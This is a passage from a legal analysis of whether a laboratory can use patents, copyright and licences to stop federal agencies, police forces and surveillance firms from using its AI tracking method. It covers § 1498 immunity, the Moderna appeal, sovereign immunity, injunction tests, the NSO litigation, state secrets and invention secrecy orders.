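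The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Order* (2026) therefore upheld Moderna's defence only for vaccines that went directly to government employees. The defence covered about 6.2 million doses, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). Arbutus could pursue Moderna over the other roughly 494 million doses.

The companies settled in early March, days before the trial. Moderna agreed to pay $950 million in July 2026 and up to $1.3 billion more if the Federal Circuit upholds the ruling on § 1498. It also accepted a judgment that it had infringed four valid patents. If Moderna pays the extra sum and later wins in a further appeal, Arbutus and Genevant must refund it with interest (IPWatchdog's *Moderna Settles with Genevant and Arbutus, Ending LNP Patent Dispute* (2026)). If the Federal Circuit finds that § 1498 protects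 only some of the public doses, the extra payment will shrink in proportion, according to ip fray's *Moderna appeals to save $1.3 billion patent dispute payout* (2026).

The full $1.3 billion would be about $2.63 for each of the 494 million doses, compared with the roughly $16.40 the government paid per dose. Arbutus and Genevant also sued the United States in the Court of Federal Claims in March to preserve their claim in case Moderna wins.

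### The appeal

The Department of Justice supported Moderna in a brief filed on 19 June 2026. It mainly argued that when the government buys goods under a contract that gives express consent, the purchase is necessarily for the government's benefit. It also pointed out that the statute covers the "use" of an invention as well as its manufacture. A test based on who receives the product can work for manufacture, but it doesn't suit the use of a method, which usually has no recipient.

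The brief also identified an odd result of Judge Wolson's reading. If the government made vaccines in its own factory and gave them to the public, § 1498 would clearly apply, but under that reading it would not apply if the government hired a company to make the same vaccines for the same people. Officials often don't know who will receive what they buy, because the government stockpiles medicines and materials for emergencies and may later send them to states, private organisations or other countries.

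The Department of Justice distinguished *Larson* because the government in that case had only reimbursed medical costs and had not required doctors to use the patented splints. The Army, by contrast, had ordered this particular vaccine and owned the doses. The National Association of Manufacturers (2026) also emphasised that § 1498 encourages companies to sell to the government.

On the other side, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus of Former Judges, Former Officials, and Academic Scholars* argued that § 1498 is an eminent domain law that does not apply when the government pays for products that private companies distribute to private citizens. The AIPLA (2026), an association of intellectual property lawyers, stressed that the infringing activity must be both for the government and authorised by it. That objection has some force. If every purchase with a consent clause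 is automatically for the government, the words "for the Government" add little in cases about government purchases, even if they still exclude activities such as the offshore drilling.

The Department of Justice has the better argument on the statute's text and on earlier decisions. The Federal Circuit heard the appeal on 5 November 2026, and one judge repeatedly asked why Moderna's vaccine work wasn't for the government, according to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*. The court apparently had not issued a decision by early December.

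The appeal also concerns indirect infringement, which *Astornet* seemed to have settled. Judge Wolson thought Arbutus could pursue Moderna for indirect infringement even over the doses given to government employees, although the final judgment cleared Moderna for those doses. If the Federal Circuit departed from its own reasoning in *Astornet* and adopted Judge Wolson's view, the laboratory could try suing a drone maker for helping the Army infringe.

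### Why weapons are an easier case

A drone that the Army buys, keeps and flies would qualify for immunity even under Judge Wolson's interpretation, which depends on who receives the product. The laboratory might argue that defence ultimately benefits the public, as vaccination does, but the Army would still be the recipient.

The academics and former officials who support Arbutus also treat military purchases differently. In an earlier brief, published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), they contrasted subsidised doses for the general public with doses that the government bought for military personnel and federal employees. Whichever side wins the appeal, the laboratory will almost certainly be unable to stop the Army's drone.

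A surveillance system that the FBI buys and operates is just as clear a case, because the FBI is a federal agency using the system for its own work. The statute does not require the people being watched to agree that the system benefits them.

Weapons that the United States buys for an ally are harder to classify. Under Judge Wolson's reading, the foreign army would be the recipient, so the contractor might lose its immunity. But *Hughes Aircraft v. United States* (1976) supports immunity. The United Kingdom would own the satellites in that case under a joint programme, but the court held that the work was for the United States government because the programme was vital to American defence. The Federal Circuit relied on that decision in *Advanced Software*.

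Companies that sell to both military and civilian customers face more risk than those that sell only to the armed forces. Rowles, whose law firm has represented Moderna in other patent matters, gives the example of an autonomous surveillance system that protects a military base and also helps manage disaster relief. He warns that a court might grant immunity for the base work and deny it for the relief work, and he wants Congress to extend § 1498 to anything a company develops or makes with the government's authorization.

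Even if Moderna wins, ordinary commercial sales will remain outside § 1498. The laboratory therefore has some leverage over a company that sells the same drone to the Army and to private security firms, because it could seek damages and an injunction over the private sales. A company that needed both markets might then choose another tracking method for all its drones. A contractor that sells only to the Pentagon would not have this reason to change.

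### Copyright in government hands

Subsection (b) applies a similar rule to copyright. When a federal agency infringes a copyright, or a contractor does so for the government with its authorization or consent, the owner can sue only the United States and only for money, normally within three years. If the Army copied the laboratory's tracking program in breach of a license that bans use in weapons, the laboratory could not get a court order to delete the copies, even if it had made the ban a condition of the license.

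Owners can also receive far less than they expect. The US Navy bought 119 licences for a program made by the German company Bitmanagement that displays three-dimensional maps and scenes, then installed it on more than 400,000 computers. Bitmanagement sued for almost $600 million. In *Bitmanagement v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit held that the Navy had implied permission to install the copies only if it tracked how many people used them. The Navy had not done so, so the copying was an infringement.

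The claims court then awarded Bitmanagement $154,400, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award in 2025. The claims court considered what the two sides would have agreed to in advance and concluded that the Navy would have paid for likely use rather than for every installed copy. Few Navy staff had ever opened the program. An army that installed a model widely but seldom used it could face a similarly small award.

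In July 2026, the Federal Circuit vacated a $12.7 million award over unauthorised copies of software for a military health records project. Law360's *Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Copyright Award Against Gov't* reports that the court did so because the trial judge had improperly relied on the project's later cancellation and had increased the damages for wilfulness.

The ruling on wilful infringement makes it harder for a laboratory to deter the government from copying its program. A private company that knowingly copies a program risks damages of up to $150,000. Against the United States, the only statutory damages included in compensation under subsection (b) are the minimum, normally $750 for each work. An agency that reads the laboratory's ban and copies the program anyway therefore owes nothing extra as punishment.

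### How much the government pays

In patent cases, courts usually measure "reasonable and entire compensation" by a reasonable royalty. The judge imagines the two sides negotiating around the time the infringement began, and looks at evidence such as existing licences for the invention or for similar inventions. The judge sets a royalty rate and applies it to a royalty base, the value of the products or parts that use the invention. The owner can also receive compensation for delayed payment.

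Take a hypothetical case in which the Army spends $500 million on a drone programme that uses the tracking method. A judge decides that the parties would have agreed to a royalty of 2% on the whole programme:

> $500 million × 2% = $10 million

The choice of base can matter as much as the rate. The government would argue that most of the $500 million pays for airframes, engines and explosives unrelated to the laboratory's invention. If the judge accepted that only $40 million of the programme's cost related to tracking, the same 2% rate would produce $800,000.

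Either sum would be small compared with the cost of the programme. The money would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a standing federal appropriation for court awards, so the Army might not have to use its drone budget.

The laboratory's refusal to license weapons would do little to raise the award, because the court assumes that the laboratory was willing to make a deal. Its other licences could lower the award. If it charged ecologists and farmers 1% to encourage them to use the method, the government could cite that rate as evidence of the method's value. Rowles says awards in the claims court may also be lower because the court assumes a bargain with the government rather than with a profitable company.

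Claims under § 1498 can take decades to resolve. Hughes Aircraft sued in 1973 over a patented system for controlling the orientation of spacecraft. In 1994, after the patent had expired, the claims court set a royalty of 1% on about $3.6 billion of spacecraft. Hughes had asked for 15%. The award came to tens of millions of dollars before compensation for delay, and appeals continued for several more years.

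Under the purchasing regulations, the government may require a contractor that supplies commercial products or services to reimburse it for patent liability. A company selling an off-the-shelf surveillance system could then have to pay for the laboratory's invention, and so might prefer a different method. But the choice would be the company's, and no court could order it to stop supplying the government.

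## Police forces, state agencies and private surveillance firms

Section 1498 protects only work for the federal government. States, cities and counties employ most American police officers, and surveillance companies sell to those forces and to private customers. The laboratory may still be able to get a court order against these users, though each has different defences.

### State agencies

States have sovereign immunity, so a patent owner generally can't sue one for damages in federal court without its consent. Congress tried to remove this protection in 1992, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Florida Prepaid Postsecondary Education Expense Board v. College Savings Bank* (1999). College Savings Bank had patented a method of financing accounts to cover future college fees, and it sued a Florida agency that ran a similar scheme. The Court held, by five votes to four, that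 Congress can't use its power over patents to remove a state's immunity. Congress can remove it to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take property without due process, but only through a law aimed at real constitutional violations.

The Supreme Court saw little evidence that states were violating the Constitution by infringing patents. In its view, infringement by a state is unconstitutional only if the state also leaves the patent owner without an adequate remedy, and Congress had barely considered what remedies the states offered. The lower court had counted eight patent suits against states in 110 years. Florida let owners seek payment through its courts or its legislature. A similar procedure in another state might bring the laboratory some money, but it would not stop a state police force from using the tracking method.

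Copyright owners have been in the same position since the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). Frederick Allen filmed the wreck of the pirate Blackbeard's ship off North Carolina. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright and State Sovereign Immunity*, the state settled one dispute with him and then posted several more videos containing his footage. Justice Kagan described the patent and copyright laws as "basically identical", and the Court struck down the copyright law too. She added that a better-targeted law might succeed, but Congress has not passed one. A state police force that copied the laboratory's program in breach of its licence would therefore owe no copyright damages in federal court.

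A state's immunity from damages does not rule out a court order to stop a violation. According to the Congressional Research Service, an owner can sue the individual official responsible and ask for an order covering future conduct. The Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Young (1908)* traces this doctrine to a dispute over whether a federal court could stop Minnesota's attorney general from enforcing an allegedly unconstitutional law that limited railway rates. The Supreme Court held that the state's immunity does not protect an official who breaks federal law.

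A court can order state police officers to stop using the tracking method, though the force may not have to pay for its use. This is nearly the reverse of the federal position, where the US Army must pay for using the method but no court will order it to stop. The laboratory would therefore rather face a state force than the Army, because it wants to stop the use, not collect royalties.

The laboratory must sue the right official, however. In *Pennington Seed v. Produce Exchange* (2006), a company accused the University of Arkansas and several of its officials of infringing a patent on a grass for feeding livestock. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2006) reported that the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal. The court reasoned that an official must have taken part in the violation, and that a general duty to supervise the university was not enough. The laboratory would need to sue, for example,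 the commander who runs the tracking system rather than the governor. Since an order against that official would cover only future use, a police force could track people for three years, stop when the laboratory sued, and owe nothing in federal court.

### City and county police

Cities and counties do not share the states' immunity. In *Lincoln County v. Luning* (1890), the Supreme Court allowed a bondholder to sue a Nevada county in federal court because a county is a corporation separate from the state. The laboratory can therefore bring the same claims against a city police department as against a company. Some county sheriffs are an exception because courts treat them as state officials, as they do in Alabama.

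A city that bought its cameras with a federal grant might argue that § 1498 protects it. *Larson v. United States* (1992), the case about splints and casts that Judge Wolson relied on in the Moderna litigation, suggests that the argument would fail. The claims court held that funding or reimbursing a health programme's costs was too remote a connection to make the government the programme's beneficiary. The patent owners in *Larson* were left without compensation, but the same reasoning would help the laboratory, because a city that can't rely on § 1498 remains open to an injunction.

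A surveillance grant resembles federal health funding. According to a paper cited by the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), the federal role in Medicare and Medicaid is "indirect" because states mostly run Medicaid and private insurers provide drug cover under Medicare. A city with a grant likewise chooses its own supplier and runs its own cameras. Grants also don't normally contain the consent clause found in purchasing contracts.

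Closer federal involvement could change the result. If city officers ran the tracker for an FBI task force on the FBI's instructions, they could be using it for the federal government and with its consent. A federal law that required cities to use the patented method might have the same effect, as the passport rules did for Japan Airlines.

### Private surveillance firms

A surveillance company's exposure depends on its customers. Suppose one company sells the same tracking system to four of them.

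| Customer | What the laboratory could seek from the company | What it could seek from the customer |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Nothing, if the government consents | Compensation from the United States |
| State police | Damages and an injunction | An order against the responsible official |
| City police | Damages and an injunction | Damages and an injunction |
| Shopping centre | Damages and an injunction | Damages and an injunction |

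Section 1498 moves a supplier's liability to the federal government, but states have no equivalent. The laboratory would do better to sue the company than its customers, because a single injunction could end the company's sales to every state and city force, though it could not cover federal sales. A company that sold mostly to the FBI could carry on much as before, but one that depended on cities would need to redesign its tracker or leave the market. If the cameras came from abroad, the laboratory could also seek an import ban.

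The laboratory's sample claim covers a method, so selling a camera does not by itself infringe it. If the company analyses customers' video on its own servers, it carries out the method and infringes directly. If the customer's equipment does the analysis, the company is liable only for encouraging or helping the customer to infringe, and only if it knew of the patent and knew that the customer's use infringed it. A letter enclosing the patent would make it harder for the company to deny that knowledge, although the company could still argue that it honestly believed its system worked differently.

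### Defence firms before a government contract

Some newer defence firms develop products with their own money and then offer them to military and civilian buyers. Rowles, writing in War on the Rocks, gives Anduril, Palantir and Shield AI as examples.

A private surveillance firm can face a patent suit long before it sells anything, because making or using a patented invention is enough to infringe. American law has almost no exception for research. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit confined the exception to work done for amusement, idle curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry. A firm that builds a drone therefore infringes the first time it tests the patented tracking method. If no agency has asked for the work, the firm has no government consent to cite and would struggle to show that it ran the test for the government rather than for itself.

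The National Association of Manufacturers told the Federal Circuit that contractors often have to build production capacity before they win a contract. A contractor would not infringe a patent on the tracker just by equipping an empty factory, but it would if it ran the tracker in sample drones there.

As the TVI Energy and AeroVironment cases showed, a firm can close this gap quite early by demonstrating its product in a bid or winning a small federal research contract, but neither step would protect its civilian sales.

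The laboratory would have to act between the first prototype and the first contract. Royalties on a few test drones would be trivial, so only an injunction would be worth the cost of a lawsuit. A trial could take years, so the laboratory would need a preliminary injunction to stop the work in the meantime. On 4 August 2026, the Federal Circuit made preliminary injunctions harder to get. Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries* (2026) reports that the court refused to presume irreparable harm when deciding whether to grant one, even where the owner has clearly shown that the patent is valid and infringed.

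### The injunction test applied to a moral objection

Even against a user with no immunity, the laboratory must satisfy all four parts of the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange, L.L.C.* (2006) to get a permanent injunction. The four parts are irreparable injury, the inadequacy of money, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Alston & Bird (2026) reports that courts granted permanent injunctions in over 90% of cases before that judgment.

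Suppose the laboratory becomes so worried about the tracking method that it ends all its licences and wants nobody to use it. A court could still grant it an injunction. The *eBay* opinion cites *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* (1908), in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that courts can't grant injunctions to a patent owner who has unreasonably declined to use the invention. Refusing everyone also makes it easier for the laboratory to argue that money is an inadequate remedy, because it has no current price for permission. But it now has no customers or sales to lose, so its case for irreparable injury rests almost entirely on its objection to the method's use.

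The closest recent guide is Judge Rodney Gilstrap's opinion in *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2026), which explains why he let Samsung keep selling its phones after the $445 million verdict. Collision, which sells no phones, argued that Samsung had denied it "veto-power control" over its own technology, much as the laboratory would argue. Judge Gilstrap accepted that Collision had suffered irreparable harm and that money was an inadequate remedy, but he relied on a commercial loss as well as the continuing infringement. Collision had wanted Samsung to adopt its design and had lost out to Samsung's own engineers. The laboratory never wanted the police as customers, so it could point only to the continuing infringement.

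Even the finding on Collision's commercial loss may be unsound. ip fray's *NPEs seeking U.S. patent injunctions won't benefit* criticises it because the loss occurred 12 years earlier, when Collision had a different business model. Crouch (2026), in *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways*, reads the decision as a middle course under which an owner that makes no products can pass the test but usually won't.

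The laboratory might have a better chance of getting an injunction against a state official than against a company. In *Odebrecht v. Florida Department of Transportation* (2013), which was not a patent case, a federal appeals court treated a contractor's losses as irreparable because the state's immunity prevented it from recovering damages. The laboratory could make the same argument about a state police force, but not about a city, because it could recover damages from a city.

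Collision lost on the other two parts of the test. It named no specific hardship that it would suffer without an injunction, and it argued that an injunction would serve the public interest because enforcing patents is generally valuable. Judge Gilstrap wanted evidence specific to the case. He also noticed that Collision had told the jury that Samsung had no adequate alternative to the invention, then told him that Samsung could easily avoid it. The laboratory would be tempted to do the same, because claiming that the police can't manage without its tracker would raise its damages but weaken its case for an injunction.

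The laboratory could prepare better evidence of hardship. If hospitals had stopped sharing scans with it because the police used its methods, or if researchers had resigned over that use, it could set that concrete injury against the cost of replacing the software. An owner that has withdrawn from the market has fewer such relationships to lose.

When the user is a police force, the public interest would probably be the hardest part of the laboratory's case for an injunction. The department would bring evidence that the tracking system had helped find missing children and solve murders. The laboratory could answer with evidence of wrongful arrests or of people afraid to attend protests, but it would be asking a patent judge to overrule a policy that elected officials had approved. In *City of Milwaukee v. Activated Sludge* (1934), an appeals court refused to shut down a sewage plant that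 infringed a patent, because closing it would have sent raw sewage into Lake Michigan, and the city had to pay instead. A tracking system is less essential than a sewage plant, especially if officers could use an older tracker, but a judge may still hesitate to order the police to stop using it.

A narrower request would have a better chance. In *i4i v. Microsoft* (2010), the Federal Circuit upheld an injunction that applied to future copies of Microsoft Word and let existing users keep theirs. The laboratory could similarly ask a court to ban new cameras while allowing the police to finish current investigations. It would also have a stronger case in a city whose laws forbade that type of surveillance.

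If the judge refuses an injunction, the police may get something close to a licence. The Federal Circuit held in *Paice v. Toyota* (2007) that a court can set a royalty for future infringement, so a city could pay a fee for each camera and keep tracking people with the court's approval.

The federal government has begun to argue for more injunctions. In 2025 the Justice Department and the patent office filed a statement in *Radian v. Samsung*, where, Noonan recounts, Samsung had argued that money would fully compensate an owner that made no products. A&O Shearman's *DOJ And USPTO Urge Courts To Consider Injunctions For Non‑Practicing Patentees* (2026) describes another statement they filed, in the Collision case, on 27 February 2026. The agencies argued that money may be inadequate even for an owner that makes no products, because patents are hard to value and damages hard to calculate, but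 they did not ask for a return to automatic injunctions. Judge Gilstrap agreed with them and still refused an injunction. The government's position could help the laboratory with the first two parts of the test, but a police force's strongest arguments concern the last two.

### WhatsApp and NSO Group

An American court has barred NSO Group, an Israeli surveillance company, from targeting WhatsApp, though not on the basis of a patent. NSO sells governments a program called Pegasus that takes over people's phones. In May 2019 it used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp sued. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of its foreign government customers, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that defence in 2021.

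In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar California law, and WhatsApp's terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, gives the sums that followed. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Hamilton limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation:

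> $444,719 × 9 = $4,002,471
>
> $4,002,471 + $444,719 = $4,447,190

Judge Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction that bars NSO from developing, using or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or creating accounts there, without written permission. NSO must also delete code that depends on the service. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. It also argued, CyberScoop reported, that the order would prevent the US government from using its products. Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction in December 2025 (Mealey's, 2025, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*). NSO's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, when the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups filed a brief defending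 the injunction (CPJ, 2026).

WhatsApp won because NSO had sent its attacks through WhatsApp's own servers. A laboratory that offered its tracker only as an online service would have a similar claim against a company that broke into the service, but not against one that read the patent and built its own tracker. The injunction also protects only WhatsApp, so NSO can look for other ways into a phone. It is harder to bring this kind of claim against American police, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigations by federal, state and local law enforcement.

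WhatsApp has also had difficulty enforcing its order. In June 2026 it asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that the company was sending malicious links again and had created 23 new accounts. Its only evidence was a declaration by a Meta investigator, who said the accounts matched technical and behavioural patterns Meta associated with NSO. Meta would not disclose the details because it feared they would help spyware makers avoid detection. On 16 October the judge denied the request because WhatsApp had not provided clear and convincing evidence. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction, which remained in place.

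In *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, Smalley (2026) quotes the judge as saying that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told Smalley that requiring fuller disclosure would give the spyware industry "complete impunity". If the laboratory suspected a police supplier of defying an injunction, it would have to meet the same standard of proof. It would also have less evidence, because a tracker running on the supplier's own computers leaves no trace on the laboratory's servers.

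## Secrecy, proof and the licences a government already holds

WhatsApp could monitor the traffic on its own servers and still could not prove that NSO had violated the injunction against it. The laboratory could not monitor a secret military programme this way. It would have to learn that the programme used its method, gather enough facts to file a lawsuit, and then prove that the system includes every element of a patent claim, perhaps while the government withheld the evidence.

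### What a finished model reveals

A trained model is a file of numbers and a program that applies them. Training adjusts the numbers many times to reduce errors on example data, but the file contains only their final values, not the rule that adjusted them or the versions the engineers threw away. Different training methods can produce models that perform equally well, and the same method can produce quite different numbers if it starts from different random values. An expert who has the whole model may therefore be unable to tell whether its makers used a patented training method. The best evidence is in the training code and logs, which the developer keeps.

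Copying a model leaves more traces. Weights adapted from a published model usually stay close to the originals, so an owner with both files can compare them. A developer can also train its model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a suspect model. These tests might show that an army took the laboratory's tracker, but not that it read the patent and trained its own tracker.

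The laboratory's sample claim on tracking is easier to check than a training claim, because its steps happen while the tracker runs. An engineer who got hold of a drone could feed it prepared video and read its memory after each frame to see which stored list it deleted and whether the encoder had changed. Footage of the drone following a lorry would show only that the tracker works, because a tracker that deletes its oldest list might look identical from outside without infringing.

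Even the operator of a system may not know whether it uses the patented handover method. An officer who is prompted to decide on a doubtful target can tell that the system has measured its uncertainty, but the patent would cover only one new way of measuring it. If a hospital supplier used the method, the laboratory could buy the product and submit hundreds of borderline scans to see which ones it referred to a radiologist, but it could not buy a classified targeting system to test in the same way.

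American patent law sometimes helps a patent owner who can't see how a rival made a product. If the owner has made a reasonable effort to find out and shows that the rival probably used the patented process, the court presumes that it did. But the presumption applies to products made by a patented process. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that the rule against importing or selling such products covers physical goods, not information. A court might well treat a trained model as information, in which case the laboratory could not rely on the presumption for a training method.

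### Enough facts to sue

A patent owner can normally start a lawsuit with facts that make infringement plausible, without full proof. The court can then order the other side to hand over code and documents. Even plausibility is difficult to establish against intelligence agencies, as a dispute over a technique close to the tracking method shows.

William Basener invented a method for finding targets in images, and the Rochester Institute of Technology patented it in 2014. The method scores each pixel by how closely it resembles a target, picks the regions around the highest-scoring pixels, then scores each region as an object. Basener's company, Geospatial Technology Associates, took an exclusive licence and sued the United States in 2016. According to the Court of Federal Claims' *Geospatial Technology Associates, LLC v. The United States* (2020), the company accused at least 22 agencies,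 including the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, and the Special Operations Command.

The court ordered the company to name the offices and programmes that had infringed and the date on which each first did so. An outsider can hardly know these details about a classified programme. In 2020 the judge found that the company had still not stated enough facts about several of the agencies. The published opinion has blanks where it describes some of the allegations.

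The date matters because an owner has six years to bring a patent claim against the United States. The Court of Federal Claims explained that the claim arises when the accused system is first available for use, and that continuing use does not revive an expired claim. A court may start the period later if the government concealed its use, but the owner must prove that too. An agency that kept its use of the tracking method quiet for six years might therefore owe the laboratory nothing.

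Geospatial's case also depended on when Basener wrote the software. He had worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as a visiting scientist in 2007 and 2008, and as a subcontractor in 2010. The government argued that he had prepared the software during this service, which would rule out a copyright claim under § 1498. He offered evidence that he wrote the important part between those two periods, in July 2009. In May 2024, eight years after the company sued, the judge ruled that the dispute had to go to trial, as Crowell & Moring's *Contractor's Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That "Must be Addressed at Trial"* (2024) reports.

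### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the US government block evidence from being disclosed in a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, and a judge must decide whether the claim is justified. If it is, the other side cannot get the evidence, however badly it needs it.

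*Crater Corporation v. Lucent Technologies, Inc* (Federal Circuit, 2005) concerned a small company, Crater, that had patented a coupler for joining fibre-optic cables under water. Crater alleged that Lucent's employees asked for its confidential drawings, promised not to make the coupler before agreeing a licence, and then made it anyway. Crater sued in 1998 for patent infringement, misuse of trade secrets and breach of contract.

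In March 1999 the government joined the case. The Secretary of the Navy gave the judge a public declaration and a classified one, saying that Crater's requests for evidence could cause "extremely grave damage to national security". The judge barred Crater from seeking any information about the making or use of its coupler, "or any coupling device", by or for the United States. Anyone could already read about the coupler in the patent, so the secrecy protected what the government did with couplers, if anything.

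Lucent then argued that § 1498 protected it because any infringement had been for the government. In 2001 the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of the patent claim on that ground. Crater could still have sought money from the United States, but it would have had to prove the use without being able to ask about it.

The 2001 ruling also revived the trade secret and contract claims, because § 1498 did not dispose of them. The government found about 26,000 relevant documents and refused to release any. The trial judge read them in private and ordered some released, but the government resisted. After reading more classified declarations, the judge dismissed the case in 2004. He reasoned that Crater could not prove its claims without the secret evidence, and that Lucent could not defend itself without saying what it had or had not done for the government.

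The Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal in 2005 but agreed that the government had properly claimed the privilege. It wanted the trial judge to establish what trade secrets Crater had and whether a contract existed before deciding which claims could go ahead. Judge Newman, who dissented in part, doubted that Crater could prove these things, because the government's privilege claim seemed to cover Crater's own information and Crater might break the secrecy order by describing what Lucent had taken. She pointed out that nobody on the panel had inspected the withheld documents, and proposed a closed trial. The case was back before the Federal Circuit in *Crater Corp. v. Lucent Technologies, Inc.* (2009), almost eleven years after Crater sued.

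*Crater* is discouraging for a laboratory that relies on contracts. If a customer promised not to build the tracker into weapons and then did so in a classified programme, the privilege could keep the laboratory from proving the breach.

The privilege can also prevent a trial on infringement even when a patent is valid. Zoltek, which owned a patent on carbon-fibre sheets, sued in 1996 over materials used in stealth aircraft, including the F-22 fighter. After the government claimed the privilege, the trial court refused Zoltek evidence about infringement by the F-22. It tried only the patent's validity and ruled the patent invalid. Justia's *Zoltek Corp. v. United States* (2016) reports that, twenty years after Zoltek sued, the Federal Circuit accepted the decision to try validity first but found errors in the invalidity ruling.

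In mid-2026 the government defeated another suit by claiming a privilege related to national security, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. The suit concerned a patent and copyrighted material covering "object-based identification software". That description matches Geospatial's software, so this was almost certainly the end of Basener's ten-year case, or at least of that stage.

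The courts have not been narrowing the state-secrets privilege. Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a Ninth Circuit decision that federal authorities said would significantly undermine the privilege. The government had asked the justices whether, when secret evidence bears on a defence, a judge must use that evidence to decide the merits before dismissing the case.

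### Secrecy orders and atomic weapons

The government can also prevent an inventor from getting a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act (35 U.S.C. § 181 onwards), defence agencies may inspect patent applications that could affect national security. If the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security, the USPTO must issue a secrecy order. It then won't publish the application, grant the patent or forward an international application. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly (PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*).

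The inventor may not disclose the invention without permission. Anyone who knowingly breaks this rule risks up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the patent office can treat the application as abandoned, which forfeits any claim to compensation. The inventor cannot easily avoid these restrictions by filing abroad first, because an invention made in the United States requires a licence before it is filed in another country, unless six months have passed since the US filing.

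An inventor can seek compensation for the harm that the order causes, for the government's use of the invention, or for both. The inventor can apply to the agency that requested the order once the patent office finds that the application would otherwise qualify for a patent. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just, and the inventor may sue for the rest. If the agency valued the laboratory's loss at $400,000 and the laboratory claimed $2 million, the agency could pay $300,000 and the laboratory would have to prove in court that it deserved the other $1.7 million. To do so, it would need evidence of what it could have earned from a technique that the order barred it from showing to customers.

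The yearly figures below for 2021 to 2024 are the patent office's counts, as reproduced in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. For 2025, the numbers of new and rescinded secrecy orders come from the essay *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, and the number imposed on private inventors comes from the video *Your patent sucks*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Of which on private inventors | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
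|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024. Most orders concern inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so an independent laboratory is unlikely to receive one. But the orders can also cover civilian technology. In 1978 the National Security Agency had one placed on the Phasorphone, a device that scrambled telephone calls to protect them from government eavesdropping. The encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* reports that the agency backed down some months later, after the inventors went to the press.

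A secrecy order on the tracking method would keep it from foreign armies better than a patent would, because they could not read about it. The order would not keep the method from the US Army, and the laboratory would have no patent to enforce against anyone. The laboratory could avoid this by publishing its paper before applying for a patent, since an order cannot make a public method secret again, but it would then give up patents in most other countries.

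The law goes further for atomic weapons. Section 2181 of title 42 bars patents on inventions useful solely in such weapons, and a patent on an invention with other uses gives its owner no rights over its use in an atomic weapon. The owner therefore can't get an injunction or ordinary damages for that use, although an inventor may apply to the government for an award. The definition of an atomic weapon excludes a separable means of transporting or propelling it, so a tracker that steered a missile would probably fall under § 1498 instead. Congress has not passed a similar rule for AI weapons and has little need to, because § 1498 already lets the government build them.

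### Inventions made with federal money

Many university laboratories have given the US government permission to use their inventions before they consider refusing it. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the government keeps a free, irrevocable, worldwide licence to use each invention or have others use it on the government's behalf. The licence covers inventions that researchers conceived or first got to work while carrying out the funded research.

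The University of South Florida sued the United States under § 1498 over patented mice that the Jackson Laboratory had bred and used for the government. The government did not dispute that it had authorised the work, which would normally have entitled the university to compensation. But the trial court ruled that the Bayh-Dole licence covered the mice, so there was no infringement to pay for. The Federal Circuit upheld the judgment in *University of South Florida, Board of Trustees v. United States* (2024). Crowell & Moring's *Federal Circuit Hints at the Scope of Government's License Rights* (2024) warns that the licence may extend to work done before the funding agreement took effect.

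The effect on AI research could be large. Suppose a doctoral student first got the tracking method to work while studying migrating geese on a National Science Foundation grant. The licence belongs to the United States as a whole, not just to the agency that paid, so the Army could put the method in a drone without asking or compensating the university. The statute also allows a funding agreement to give the government extra rights that it needs to meet international commitments, including agreements on weapons development. Standard grant rules reserve a similar free licence over copyrighted work, which can include the tracker's code. A university that wants to keep any claim against the government has to fund the work from non-federal sources and keep it separate from federally funded research.

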